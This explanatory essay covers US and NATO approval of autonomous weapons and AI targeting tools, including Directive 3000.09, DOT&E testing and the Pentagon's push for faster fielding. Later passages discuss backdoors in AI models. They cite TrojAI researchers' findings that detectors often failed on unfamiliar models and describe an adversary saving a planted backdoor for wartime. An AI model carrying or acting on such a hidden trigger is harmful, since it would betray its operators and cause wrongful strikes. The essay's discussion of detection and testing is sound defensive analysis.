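In the United States, who decides whether to field a system depends largely on whether it counts as an autonomous weapon. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on such weapons, defines one as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Three officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before the armed services field it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment,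 and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Some defensive weapons are exempt, including certain supervised systems that protect bases and ships from sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The directive also requires DOT&E, the independent testing office, to judge whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have passed rigorous tests in realistic conditions, including "potential adversary action" (quoted by the National Academies). DOT&E now has far fewer staff for this work than it had when the directive was issued.

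Maven seems to fall outside the three officials' review because a person orders each strike. Such software goes through ordinary purchasing and cybersecurity approval, even though its errors can also lead to a strike on the wrong building.

The boundary between the two kinds of system may be moving. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. People also disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, so two officials could disagree about whether the same system needs the senior review.

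The Pentagon is also reorganising its work on these weapons. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth created a post for a manager of unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership. In October he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

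Congress has mostly asked for information and left approval to the Pentagon. The defence policy law for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes to the directive within 30 days, and the law for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The security framework required by the 2026 law would add conditions for suppliers.

NATO has no equivalent panel for its members' weapons, and each country decides for itself what to field. The alliance's principles for responsible use, adopted in 2021, require that people can detect unintended behaviour in an AI system and switch it off. A member could formally meet that requirement and still lack the staff to keep operating without the system.

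### Speed against longer testing

Hegseth is the most prominent advocate of accepting more risk in purchasing so that weapons reach troops sooner. His counter-drone guidance applies this view to weapons that can take out drones, and Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes it as an attempt to reform their lengthy approval process. The revised targeting doctrine argues more broadly that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries may require completely autonomous systems.

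Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, and his colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated AI red team or a certification body to test models rigorously before using them in critical systems. They recommend this because, in their own results, detectors often failed on unfamiliar models and repairs could not guarantee a clean model. If testers miss a backdoor in peacetime, it may be impossible to remove in time once war has begun.

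Hegseth's case is strong for a counter-drone weapon at a base that drones attack every night. Each week of delay does visible harm, the weapon's mistakes soon become obvious, and a fault in it affects one base. His case is much weaker for a targeting model that the ministry will copy to every command. Early use would expose accidental errors that engineers could correct, but it would reveal little about a backdoor that an enemy is saving for war.

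The ministry would learn very little from another year of ordinary peacetime runs, but it might learn a great deal from a month of scans, staged wartime conditions and comparisons with an independent model. Much of that work can start before the ministry signs the contract. The ministry can then field the model early for tasks whose answers a person can easily check, and wait to use it for target selection until the slower checks are finished.
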